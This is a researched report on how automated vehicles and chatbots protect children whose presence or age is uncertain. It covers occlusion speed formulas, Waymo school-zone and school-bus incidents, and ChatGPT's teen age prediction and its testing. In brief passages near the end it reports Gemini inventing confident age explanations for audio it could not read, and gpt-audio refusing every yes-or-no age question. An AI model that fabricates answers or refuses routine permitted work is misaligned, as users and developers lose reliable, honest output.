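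The same paper also proposes that vehicles recognise pedestrians who intend to yield, so that the vehicles needn't brake for them. This would avoid some needless braking, but it carries more risk, because here the label removes a protection. A child who stops at the kerb and then runs after a ball could look like someone who has decided to wait.

### Maps of occupied space

Many newer systems build a map close to the one in the union argument. They divide the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called *voxels*, and predict which are occupied. Older detectors draw a box around each object of a known type. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) argues that voxels work better for hazards such as overturned vehicles and fallen rubble, because these don't fit neatly into a box or a fixed list of types.

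But these maps usually contain labels too. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025) defines the task as determining whether a specific category of thing occupies each voxel. A model may therefore label an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa, as a car. A vehicle that avoids all occupied space will still avoid it, but may drive into the sofa if the model marks those voxels as empty.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, studied how such models handle objects that were not in their training data. They used an image generator to add 26 kinds of unfamiliar object to real street scenes, and worked out which voxels each object would fill. Existing models tended to assign the objects to familiar categories. The researchers then built a model that also scores how unfamiliar each voxel's contents seem.

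The model's scores were weak. AuROC, the measure used, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar voxel scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The model reached 65.5% on one of the artificial datasets, 47.9% on the other and 65.4% on real lidar recordings of unusual objects. A designer could not rely on the model to apply extra caution only to the objects it flags as unfamiliar.

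A follow-up paper, *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), describes the earlier model confidently labelling clothing as a cyclist. It traces such errors partly to categories that are rare in the training data. The model represents these categories poorly and assigns them to unfamiliar objects. The proposed remedy stores a typical pattern for each category and checks how well each voxel matches it. On one of the artificial datasets, this raised a measure of how well the model finds unfamiliar objects by 19 percentage points. For the rare categories, the overlap between predicted and correct voxels rose by 24.8%.

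A related weakness is that most occupancy models produce one answer per voxel, assuming the image features they extract are stable enough to support it. *VoxSAOR* (2026), from November, adds an estimate of how much those features vary within each category, and developers can attach it to existing camera-based models.

These improvements matter most when the planner uses the labels. For plain avoidance, it matters more how often a model marks a solid, unfamiliar object as empty space, which a score for recognising unfamiliarity doesn't measure directly. A vehicle could still avoid a fallen sofa if its model labelled every one as a car, but a model with better labels might still leave a few low obstacles off the map.

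Camera-based maps also lack the geometric method's main advantage. Trained networks produce these maps, and nobody has proved a minimum height or distance at which they will mark an obstacle. A designer can combine the two methods by letting either one mark space as occupied and neither clear space that the other has marked. This protects a person whom only one method detects, but it causes more false alarms. The planner then needs a cautious assumption about how the unlabelled object will move, or it will repeat the mistake made in Tempe.

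## Road vehicles: setting speed for people who cannot be seen

An approaching car's sensors can't detect a child hidden between two parked vans, so its software can't label the child or mark the ground as occupied. The software can still work out which areas are hidden, assume somebody may be standing there, and drive slowly enough to stop if they step out. This protects people without identifying them, but the designer has to decide how fast to assume a hidden person can move.

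### From a hidden area to a speed

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes how a car can set its speed when passing parked vehicles. The planner looks for hidden areas large enough to conceal a person. In each one, it places an imaginary pedestrian at the point closest to the car's path and assumes a top speed for them. It then chooses a speed from which the car could stop before the point where the two would meet. This speed limit ends once the pedestrian could no longer get in front of the car.

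A car at speed *v* needs a distance of *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *L* is the delay before braking starts and *a* is the braking rate. Setting this equal to the distance to the meeting point gives the speed formula used for the lidar check in the previous section.

With 10 m of clear view, a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the highest safe speed is about 8.8 m/s (32 km/h). At 13.4 m/s (48 km/h), a car needs about 19.5 m to stop. If someone steps out 10 m ahead, the car covers 6.7 m before the brakes act and hits them at about 11.5 m/s.

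Graubohm and colleagues use more cautious values (a delay of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s²), which lower the safe speed for stopping within 10 m to 6.6 m/s.

### How fast the hidden person moves

The 8.8 m/s limit works for a pedestrian of any speed, provided the car has 10 m of warning. If someone steps out when the car is only 4 m away, it can't stop in that distance, though its front may get past before the person reaches its path.

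Suppose the person comes into view at a distance *d* to the side of the car's path and moves towards it at speed *u*. They need a time *d*/*u* to get there, during which a car that keeps its speed travels *vd*/*u*. If the car is closer than that when the person appears, its front passes first. If it is farther away than its stopping distance, it can stop. A steady speed is therefore safe if the stopping distance is no longer than *vd*/*u*, which simplifies to:

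*v* ≤ 2*a*(*d*/*u* − *L*)

This table gives the highest steady speed for three gaps between the hidden person and the car's path, with the same delay and braking as in the first example.

| Hidden person | 1 m gap | 2 m gap | 3 m gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child dummy in crash tests, 5 km/h | 11 km/h | 47 km/h | 84 km/h |
| Adult walking at 1.6 m/s | 6 km/h | 38 km/h | 69 km/h |
| Child running at 10 km/h | None | 11 km/h | 29 km/h |

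With a 1 m gap, the running child reaches the car's path in 0.36 s, before the brakes act. No steady speed is safe, so the car would have to slow almost to a stop as it approached. The formula also leaves out people who run into the side of the car, which can happen even when the car is stopped.

The crash-test speed comes from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, which moves a child dummy out from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h. EU rules for automated vehicles use the same speed for pedestrians in collision-avoidance tests. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run twice as fast. These tests measure how well a car reacts in an emergency, so a good result doesn't show that the car was travelling at a sensible speed beforehand.

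The planner can't give a hidden child special treatment, because it can't tell whether someone it can't see is a child or an adult. In Germany, drivers may generally trust adults to follow traffic rules, unless those adults show clear signs of impaired judgement, but may not trust children in the same way. To respect this distinction strictly, the planner would have to assume a child behind every parked vehicle. It would also have to consider more hiding places, because a child fits into areas too small to conceal an adult.

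Driving this cautiously is slow. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing three large recreational vehicles in a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic left a gap of 0.325 m. The trip took 16.8 seconds with no allowance for hidden people. Allowing for hidden pedestrians walking at 1.6 m/s increased it to 29.1 seconds and lowered the car's speed limit to as little as 0.46 m/s. Allowing for sprinting pedestrians, slow reactions and black ice increased the trip to 76 seconds.

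They chose a hard case, because a car that can move over needs to slow much less. They still conclude that such driving would be intolerable in traffic. They suggest changing streets so that people can't step out right beside moving cars, or agreeing publicly that some of these collisions will remain unavoidable.

### What a car may assume about other people

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines safe distances between vehicles. For example, a following car must be able to avoid a collision even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The calculation assumes that the following car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. When a distance becomes unsafe, both cars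 must make a "proper response", such as braking.

They prove that if every car on a multi-lane road always responds properly, no two cars will collide. A car must also try to avoid a crash caused by another driver's mistake, if it can do so without causing a second crash.

A car can't rely on a child who runs into the road to respond properly. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* therefore considers all the paths a pedestrian might take on a residential street, within limits on how sharply they can turn. RSS also sets conditions under which the car isn't responsible for a collision with a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. As Graubohm and colleagues quote them, the car must stop accelerating once the pedestrian becomes visible, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's.

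Under the speed condition, a car that averages 9 km/h could hit a child running at 10 km/h without being responsible, but would be responsible for hitting a toddler walking at 3 km/h. The rule allows a higher speed for the running child, even though the car has less time to stop. That may make sense for assigning blame, but it doesn't work well for preventing injuries.

A car can't know in advance how fast a hidden person will move, so to avoid responsibility for a collision it has to allow for a slow walker. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas. Yet Mobileye calculates that a car passing parked cars 5 m away would have to drive below 1 m/s if the hidden person might be a sprinter, and calls this "too defensive". Graubohm and colleagues find the two positions contradictory and say Mobileye doesn't explain the assumptions behind its conditions.

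IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, takes a more general approach by listing what the safety models in automated vehicles must assume about other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as *reasonably foreseeable* if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". One of its scenarios is an intersection where a tree, building or bus hides other road users.

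The overview expresses these assumptions as upper or lower limits, such as that a pedestrian moves no faster than *v*ₘₐₓ, but gives no number for *v*ₘₐₓ. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) shows how to derive such limits from recorded traffic.

The allowed vehicle speed depends heavily on the assumed maximum pedestrian speed. One study listed in IEEE's overview measured a maximum walking speed of 1.8 m/s in a laboratory, while another found a maximum of 4.6 m/s among jaywalkers at intersections. For a 3 m gap, the formula above allows 59 km/h with the first figure and 8 km/h with the second.

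A child running at 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) is within the jaywalkers' limit but well above the walking limit. The overview puts all pedestrians, including children, in one category, so whether a model protects children depends on the limit its designer chooses. If most of the recorded pedestrians are adults at crosswalks, a limit based on that data may easily be too low for children.

IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that adds scenarios and road users. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. Graubohm and colleagues object to leaving such choices to developers, because those choices determine which collisions society accepts. Companies have the driving data and engineering knowledge, but they cannot work out from either how much delay a child's safety justifies.

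Following the IEEE standard also doesn't make the whole vehicle safe. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, such as the unstable labels that contributed to the Tempe crash.

### Slowing down only where someone could be

A planner can save time by remembering what it has already seen. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) keeps track of where hidden road users could be. If the sensors saw an area empty half a second ago, anyone there now must have entered since then. A child running at 10 km/h could be at most 1.4 m into it.

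Their planner then considers an optimistic future, in which visible road users do what the software predicts and nobody emerges from a hidden area, and worse ones, in which hidden road users may be anywhere they could have reached. The car can follow a plan based on the optimistic future as long as it can still respond safely to the others. The planner also accounts for what the car will see next, so it can plan to speed up if a side street turns out to be empty. Nyberg and colleagues report that this makes the car less cautious than simpler methods while keeping the guarantee against collisions.

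That guarantee covers hidden road users who follow the traffic rules, so it does not cover a child who runs out in the middle of a block. The planner also assumes that the sensors correctly detect everything in view. The motivating examples were Waymo crashes at intersections in which a bus, truck or SUV hid a car or cyclist.

Remembering which areas were empty is also less reliable beside parked cars, because people may get out of them. Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover a child who jumps out of a car at the roadside.

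Once a pedestrian is in view, the planner can use a simpler default. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats anyone on the road ahead within twice the car's braking distance as critical. At 13.4 m/s with braking at 7 m/s², this threshold is about 26 m. The planner must recognise a pedestrian, but it doesn't need to determine whether the person is a child or intends to yield.

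### Caution tied to a place or time

A school zone is a compromise between driving as if there were a child behind every parked car and trying to recognise children. It lowers the speed limit where children are common, sometimes only at certain hours, so a vehicle can follow the limit using a map and a clock. In the earlier notation, the protected share *p* is high there. Everyone in the zone gets the same protection, including a short adult whom a detector would have labelled a child.

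Designers can extend this idea beyond official zones. According to a presentation on RSS published by NIST, the US standards institute, people are more likely to walk and play in the street in neighbourhoods without sidewalks. A planner could therefore assume faster or less predictable pedestrians there.

With the delay and braking used above, a car needs 14.5 m to stop from 25 mph but only 6.6 m from 15 mph. But the protection from a lower speed depends on where the zone ends, and a child may cross just outside it.

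On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last vehicle in a queue in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. The girl reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

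Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, by these figures the robotaxi had less than a fifth of the energy on impact that it would have had at 14 mph.

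The comparison favours Waymo partly because it starts when the girl is already emerging. It appears to give the human driver the same 17 mph starting speed, so it measures reactions and braking but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a queue outside a school. Some would have been, but Graubohm and colleagues note that many drivers don't slow down much for hidden areas.

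Waymo's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a lower speed would have helped. Braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes as much distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. With the same reaction time and braking, a car that started at 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching her. The margin is small and the speeds are approximate, but extending the 15 mph zone by a few car lengths might have prevented the collision.

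NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January to examine whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The NTSB is investigating separately and published only preliminary facts in March, without a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation on 9 November but reported no outcome.

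### Stopping for a school bus

A vehicle can slow down in a school zone without recognising anything in the street, but to obey the law on school buses it has to recognise both the bus and its stop signals, and respond correctly. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. A car that did the same for every large stationary vehicle would get stuck behind delivery trucks.

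Waymo's vehicles repeatedly failed to wait for stopped school buses in autumn 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A robotaxi came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off.

The vehicles recognised the bus correctly, but its label triggered two conflicting rules and they followed the wrong one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had also programmed its vehicles not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release in August changed how the vehicles predicted what others would do. Some of them then stopped for a bus, but drove on because their software classified them as being in its way.

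Waymo updated the vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A robotaxi stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This was *release on evidence*, but the worker supplied the wrong evidence. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers did not reliably stop either.

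On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal. But the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the update was much longer, so this doesn't show that the update made no difference. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

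In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the usual pick-up and drop-off times, a remedy that didn't depend on recognising buses. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. A pause would protect children even if the software or a remote worker misread a bus's signals, but passengers would lose the service at those times, and the pause wouldn't cover buses running outside the usual hours.

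A speed limit for hidden areas could serve as a backup at any hour. If a robotaxi wrongly decides to pass a bus, leaving a 2 m gap, the formula above limits it to 11 km/h in case a child runs out from in front of the bus. Passing would still be illegal, but the car could stop for the child or get past before the child reached its path.

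## Chatbots: what happens when the user's age is uncertain

OpenAI turns on ChatGPT's teen protections when it has reason to think that an account belongs to someone under 18. The protections therefore depend on a conclusion about the user, whereas a car can slow down beside a parked van without knowing whether a child is behind it. OpenAI has promised to be careful when it can't tell a user's age. How much that helps a teenager depends on what the precautions are and how long OpenAI takes to reach a conclusion.

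### How ChatGPT sorts its users

ChatGPT for Teens launched on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. If a user gives an adult date of birth, the system can therefore still move the account to the teen version later.

OpenAI misses fewer teenagers if either stated age or its age estimate is enough to keep a user out of the adult version. Suppose that 100 new users are teenagers, that 60 of them give their real age, and that the estimate misses 12% of the other 40. About five teenagers end up in the adult version, compared with 12 if OpenAI relied on the estimate alone. The real gain may be smaller because OpenAI also uses stated age in the estimate, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 may push the estimate towards "adult".

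The teen version of ChatGPT is the same app running the same model. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on together. A teenager wrongly labelled as an adult therefore gets none of them, including the limits on role-play, the reminders to take a break and a content filter that teenagers can't switch off. They may also see advertisements, which OpenAI doesn't show to users it identifies as teenagers.

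When an adult uses Persona's check to leave the teen version, Persona deletes the selfie or identity document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. But OpenAI's help page says an account also leaves the teen version if ChatGPT "determines" that the user is 18 or older, and it doesn't explain whether a new estimate is enough. If it is, a teenager whom the system had correctly identified could lose the protections because of one later mistake, without showing a document.

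### Before there is an estimate

In September 2025, while still building the system, OpenAI promised to "default to the under-18 experience" when it was unsure of someone's age or had incomplete information. By the rollout in January 2026, the promised default had become "a safer experience", which is not necessarily the teen version.

According to OpenAI, its system can take up to two weeks to make an age prediction for a new account (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Until then, users get some added content protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

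OpenAI knows least about a user during those two weeks, so its original promise would have helped most then, but keeping it would have been unpopular with adults. In the example above, 940 of the 1,000 new users claim to be adults, and 40 of those are teenagers. Starting all 940 in the teen version would restrict 900 adults for up to two weeks, or until they verified their age. That is worthwhile if leaving one teenager without the full protections for that time is more than 22.5 times as bad as restricting one adult (900/40). The interim protections reduce both the benefit to teenagers and the added burden on adults, since they already prevent some of the harm and restrict adults a little.

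People who use ChatGPT without logging in are a harder case, because most of the signals of age come from an account's history. OpenAI doesn't specify in its January announcement or on its help page which version these users get. Taken literally, its promise of a safer experience covers them, since their information is about as incomplete as it can be.

OpenAI's other descriptions don't make clear what happens to someone who only claims to be an adult. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a short undated table, lists the adult experience as the default for adults and the teen experience as the default for teens. It doesn't specify whether "adults" means people who state an adult age or people the system has judged to be adults.

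This table shows what the published rules imply for a 15-year-old with an account.

| What the 15-year-old does | What OpenAI concludes | Version they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States their real age | Under 18 | ChatGPT for Teens |
| Claims to be an adult | Nothing yet, for up to two weeks | Some added protections |
| Claims to be an adult | Under 18 | ChatGPT for Teens |
| Claims to be an adult | Unsure | "A safer experience" |
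| Claims to be an adult | Adult | Adult version |
| Takes Persona's check, which wrongly passes them | Adult, with no further estimates | Adult version |

The last two rows, in which a confident mistake removes the protection, make this a *fallback default*.

### Testers who said they were 13

The Youth AI Safety Institute published its test of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. Its researchers ran a set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August. After the new teen version launched, they confirmed that their accounts were in it and ran the same prompts again. Altogether they tested more than 4,000 prompts.

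In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers also checked whether ChatGPT would notice a teenager using an adult account. They sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in at least one reply, which began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing". But OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

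OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take two weeks. The test lasted seven days, so it doesn't show that the accounts would have stayed in the adult version permanently. The testers were also imitating children, and although they could bring up a 13-year-old's topics, their hours of use and other habits may have looked like an adult's. Still, the test shows that someone can tell ChatGPT they are 13 and remain in the adult version for days.

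A single statement about age may be unreliable, because a parent might paste in a child's message or a novelist might write in a child's voice. But if a user repeatedly claims to be 13, the probability that they are a minor is surely above the 1.4% threshold from the earlier chatbot example.

When a user claims to be 13, OpenAI could also apply the teen protections to that conversation immediately and leave the account's classification to the slower system. A novelist would lose some freedom in one chat, but a real 13-year-old would be protected in the chat where they disclosed their age.

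The rest of the test, on accounts that OpenAI had correctly labelled as belonging to teenagers, showed that a correct label doesn't guarantee that the protections work. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play and encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before the launch. But among prompts that the institute's clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

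That comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the teen version from that of other changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT over the summer. OpenAI also disputes the direction of the change. According to Fried, the company says its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period.

The alerts to parents had a weakness similar to age prediction's, because they also seemed to need evidence to build up over time. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. They received only four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

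In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI responds that most of this testing may have finished before the parental controls became active, which can take several hours. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after that period. Both may be right about different accounts, and a test that recorded when the controls became active on each account would settle the disagreement.

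Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it evaluates. The institute discloses its industry funding and says it has complete editorial independence. Pressure from funders would more likely have softened the verdict, but the institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. The institute is also campaigning for stronger protections, which is a reason to look at its individual results before its overall rating.

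### Where the 12% figure comes from

The 12% miss rate in the worked examples matches a figure that news outlets have often repeated about ChatGPT. The reported figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plans for an adult mode. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* attributes it to inside sources who spoke to the newspaper.

Later accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the system was mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time "at one point". The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says this happened "at times", while Tangermann writes that the system "has been" making these mistakes. None of the three reports when the error rate was measured, how many accounts it covered or how OpenAI established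 the users' true ages.

The 12% figure is the share of minors misclassified as adults. If OpenAI relies on the age estimate for all of the roughly 100 million teenagers who used ChatGPT each week, 12 million of them would get the adult version. If the 12% applies only to teenagers who claim to be adults, and half of all teenagers do, the total is 6 million. If OpenAI measured the rate on all teenagers, including those who stated their real age, the rate among those who lied could be higher than 12%.

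A designer also needs the false-alarm rate at the same setting to interpret a miss rate. OpenAI could have reduced the 12% miss rate by placing more adults in the teen version, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were already getting stuck there. OpenAI told the Journal that its system meets industry standards and that no such system can be foolproof.

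The 12% figure is weak evidence of the share of teenagers the model now misclassifies as adults, because it predates ChatGPT for Teens by at least five months and OpenAI has said that it keeps refining the model. The erotic chats that made the figure newsworthy had not yet launched, so the misclassified teenagers got only the ordinary adult version.

### Guessing a child's age from speech

Outside researchers can't easily test ChatGPT's age prediction because they don't have its account data. Stewart and colleagues tested something simpler, whether language models that accept audio could recognise a child's voice. They used two existing sets of recordings of American children. One set contained 28 children aged 5 to 10, and they drew 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11 from the other.

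The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and its successor gpt-audio, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. All are older than the best models now available. For each clip, the researchers asked whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was. They asked each question three times. Because no child was near 13, every "yes" to the first question was a clear error.

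The miss rate varied with the model and the recordings, and GPT-4o had both the lowest and the highest. It wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 2.5% of its answers when the clips were about 30 seconds long, and in 42.5% when the researchers cut the same recordings to about six seconds. A company that tested its age check on long clips could badly overestimate how well it would work on a short request.

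The models' age estimates were often less accurate from transcripts than from audio. Gemini and GPT-4o each estimated that the children were over 13 in 51.7% of their answers when given transcripts of the 30-second clips, compared with 11.6% and 2.5% respectively when given the audio. A product that converts speech to text before passing it to the model discards the pitch and articulation that make a child's voice recognisable.

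Repeating an age check gives a child more chances to pass it. In a test with nine kinds of background noise, Gemini mistook children for over-13s in 6.1% of its answers. But the researchers asked about each child 27 times, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the mistakes had been independent, about 82% would have passed at least once (1 − 0.939²⁷). The actual figure was lower because some children were more likely than others to pass. With a 6.1% error rate and independent mistakes, a child who could retry twice would have about a 17% chance of passing.

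Going by the majority of answers would have caught every child in that test. It worked much less well on the six-second clips from the older children, where 12% to 38% of them passed on most of their answers. More answers help only if the model's mistakes vary, because a child the model consistently mistakes for a teenager will also pass on most answers.

### Errors that looked like answers

The researchers also discovered that a software library had encoded some of the recordings twice, so Gemini received an unreadable string instead of audio. It still returned age estimates for 70 of 84 clips, with explanations about the resonant pitch of mature voices. The average estimate was 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. With a corrected version of the library, Gemini's estimate for one 7-year-old fell from 48 to 7.

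A broken connection caused the model to give these children a confident but wrong label, so a fallback default that checked only whether the model had answered would have treated them as adults. The fault lasted for months, partly because the researchers first looked for explanations in the recordings. They recommend checking that the model receives the same audio that the product sent.

A second problem appeared when OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview in May 2026. Its replacement, gpt-audio, refused to answer each of the two yes-or-no questions all 924 times. When asked to estimate age, it sometimes responded, but only to request the clip it should already have received. A company that had approved its age check with the old model would have had no working check after the switch.

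Models also contradicted themselves in 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers, placing the same speaker over 18 but not over 13. Software that asks only one question can't detect this contradiction. When the researchers counted a speaker as over 13 only if both the yes-or-no answer and the numerical estimate put them over 13, the miss rate for audio fell below 3% in ten of twelve cases. The rule worked least well for Nemotron on the six-second clips, where 23.6% of the children still passed at least once. As with OpenAI's use of stated age and prediction, either signal can keep the protection on.

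GPT-4o's results on those short clips depend heavily on how missing answers are treated. It gave 259 valid answers in 750 attempts, and 110 of those answers were misses. The other 491 attempts produced 284 technical errors, 166 refusals and 41 unclear replies.

| Treatment of the 491 missing answers | Children treated as over 13 | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 110 of 259 | 42.5% |
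| Fail-safe: treat the speaker as a child | 110 of 750 | 14.7% |
| Fail-open: treat the speaker as over 13 | 601 of 750 | 80.1% |

The model and its answers are the same in all three rows. Switching this product from fail-open to fail-safe would protect 491 more attempts out of 750 without improving the model. Most of the missing answers were technical errors, so a designer who had planned only for refusals would have overlooked most of them.

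The fail-safe rule missed 14.7% of the children. Most of the other 85.3% got the child's version because the model had failed to answer, not because it had recognised them as children. If adults' clips failed equally often, about 65% of adults would get the child's version for the same reason. Because gpt-audio never answered, a fail-safe product using it would give every child and adult the child's version, which is in effect a *rule for everyone*.

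The study included no adult speakers, so it can't show how many adults a real product would restrict. It also didn't test software built specifically to estimate age from speech, or a full system that combines speech with account history. Its miss rates therefore don't apply to ChatGPT, but any system that uses a model for one part of an age check still has to decide how to handle missing results.

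### When a conversation gives too little away

A chatbot embedded in another company's website may have only the conversation from which to estimate a user's age. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system for this case in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. A language model looks for clues such as school timetables, exams, rent or work shifts, and must link each one to the user. "My daughter has a maths test" is about someone else, and "I hated school" may be an adult's memory.

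The system records quotations that support its conclusion, lists clues pointing each way, and then labels the user a minor or an adult. If it marks the evidence as insufficient, it labels the user an adult. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that this means only that the dialogue doesn't support minor status and "does not verify adulthood".

This is a reasonable way for a benchmark to fit every case into one of two labels. But a product that did the same and turned protections on only for the label "minor" would fail open. A teenager who typed two short sentences would probably get the adult version because they had revealed so little. The researchers say a deployed system could instead ask the user for clarification or apply a cautious policy. That would require keeping "insufficient evidence" as a separate result, which their benchmark doesn't test.

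The system found 90.4% of the minors in 1,665 test dialogues, none of which directly stated the speaker's age or school stage. When it labelled someone a minor, it was right 93.6% of the time, but half of the test speakers were minors. If only a tenth of a chatbot's users were under 18 and the error rates stayed the same, only about 62% of the users it labelled minors would be minors. About 1.1% of the users it labelled adults would be minors.

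Those error rates may not carry over to real users. The researchers generated the dialogues, all in Chinese, partly from anonymised requests for psychological help and partly from the topics of school textbooks and adult courses. Real teenagers may reveal less or deliberately give a false impression. People also found the task hard. Fifty adults read 40 dialogues, most of them difficult, and were right 72.6% of the time overall but only 54.8% on the borderline ones.

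The system can also miss minors at an earlier step, when it decides whether to estimate age at all, which is meant to avoid profiling people needlessly. On a separate set of test requests, it started an estimate in 86.1% of the cases that called for one. If both steps made mistakes independently at these rates, the system would find only about 78% of minors (0.861 × 0.904). The other 22% would include teenagers whose age it never estimated, and a product that treated anyone without a "minor" label as an adult would leave them unprotected too.

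A product can avoid most of this by reversing the default and leaving the protections on when it has too little evidence of a user's age or skips the estimate. Estimating age less often for the sake of privacy would then no longer conflict with protecting teenagers, though more adults would face restrictions.

### How other companies treat uncertain users

Other developers face the same choice, and the policies they announced in 2025 and early 2026 differ mainly in what happens to users they identify as minors.

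Google announced in July 2025 that it would begin estimating the ages of US account holders from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched. An adult whom Google wrongly placed under 18 could correct the error with an identity document or a selfie. OpenAI's arrangement is similar, but Google has a longer history to draw on for people who have used its services for years.

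Stewart and colleagues note that Meta also uses age prediction to decide which safeguards apply. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version. People who claimed to be adults would also lose access if Meta suspected, based on its age prediction, that they were teenagers. Teenagers who claimed to be adults and did not raise suspicion would keep access.

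Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. It planned to identify them with its own age model and outside services, including Persona. Ending the chat removes the risk that a teen version will fail to protect teenagers who are correctly identified, but it does not protect those the checks mistake for adults.

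Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. In December 2025, it described software that flags users who say in a conversation that they are under 18, so that it can review their accounts and disable those it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Under this policy, a statement like the Common Sense Media testers' should at least prompt a review. But the policy is fail-open for minors who give no sign of their age, because it treats them as adults.

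Shutting teenagers out also gives them a stronger reason to hide their age. A 15-year-old who tells ChatGPT their age gets a more restricted chatbot, while one who tells Claude may lose the account. Fewer teenagers will tell the truth when they have more to lose by it, so the company has to depend more on its estimate of their age.

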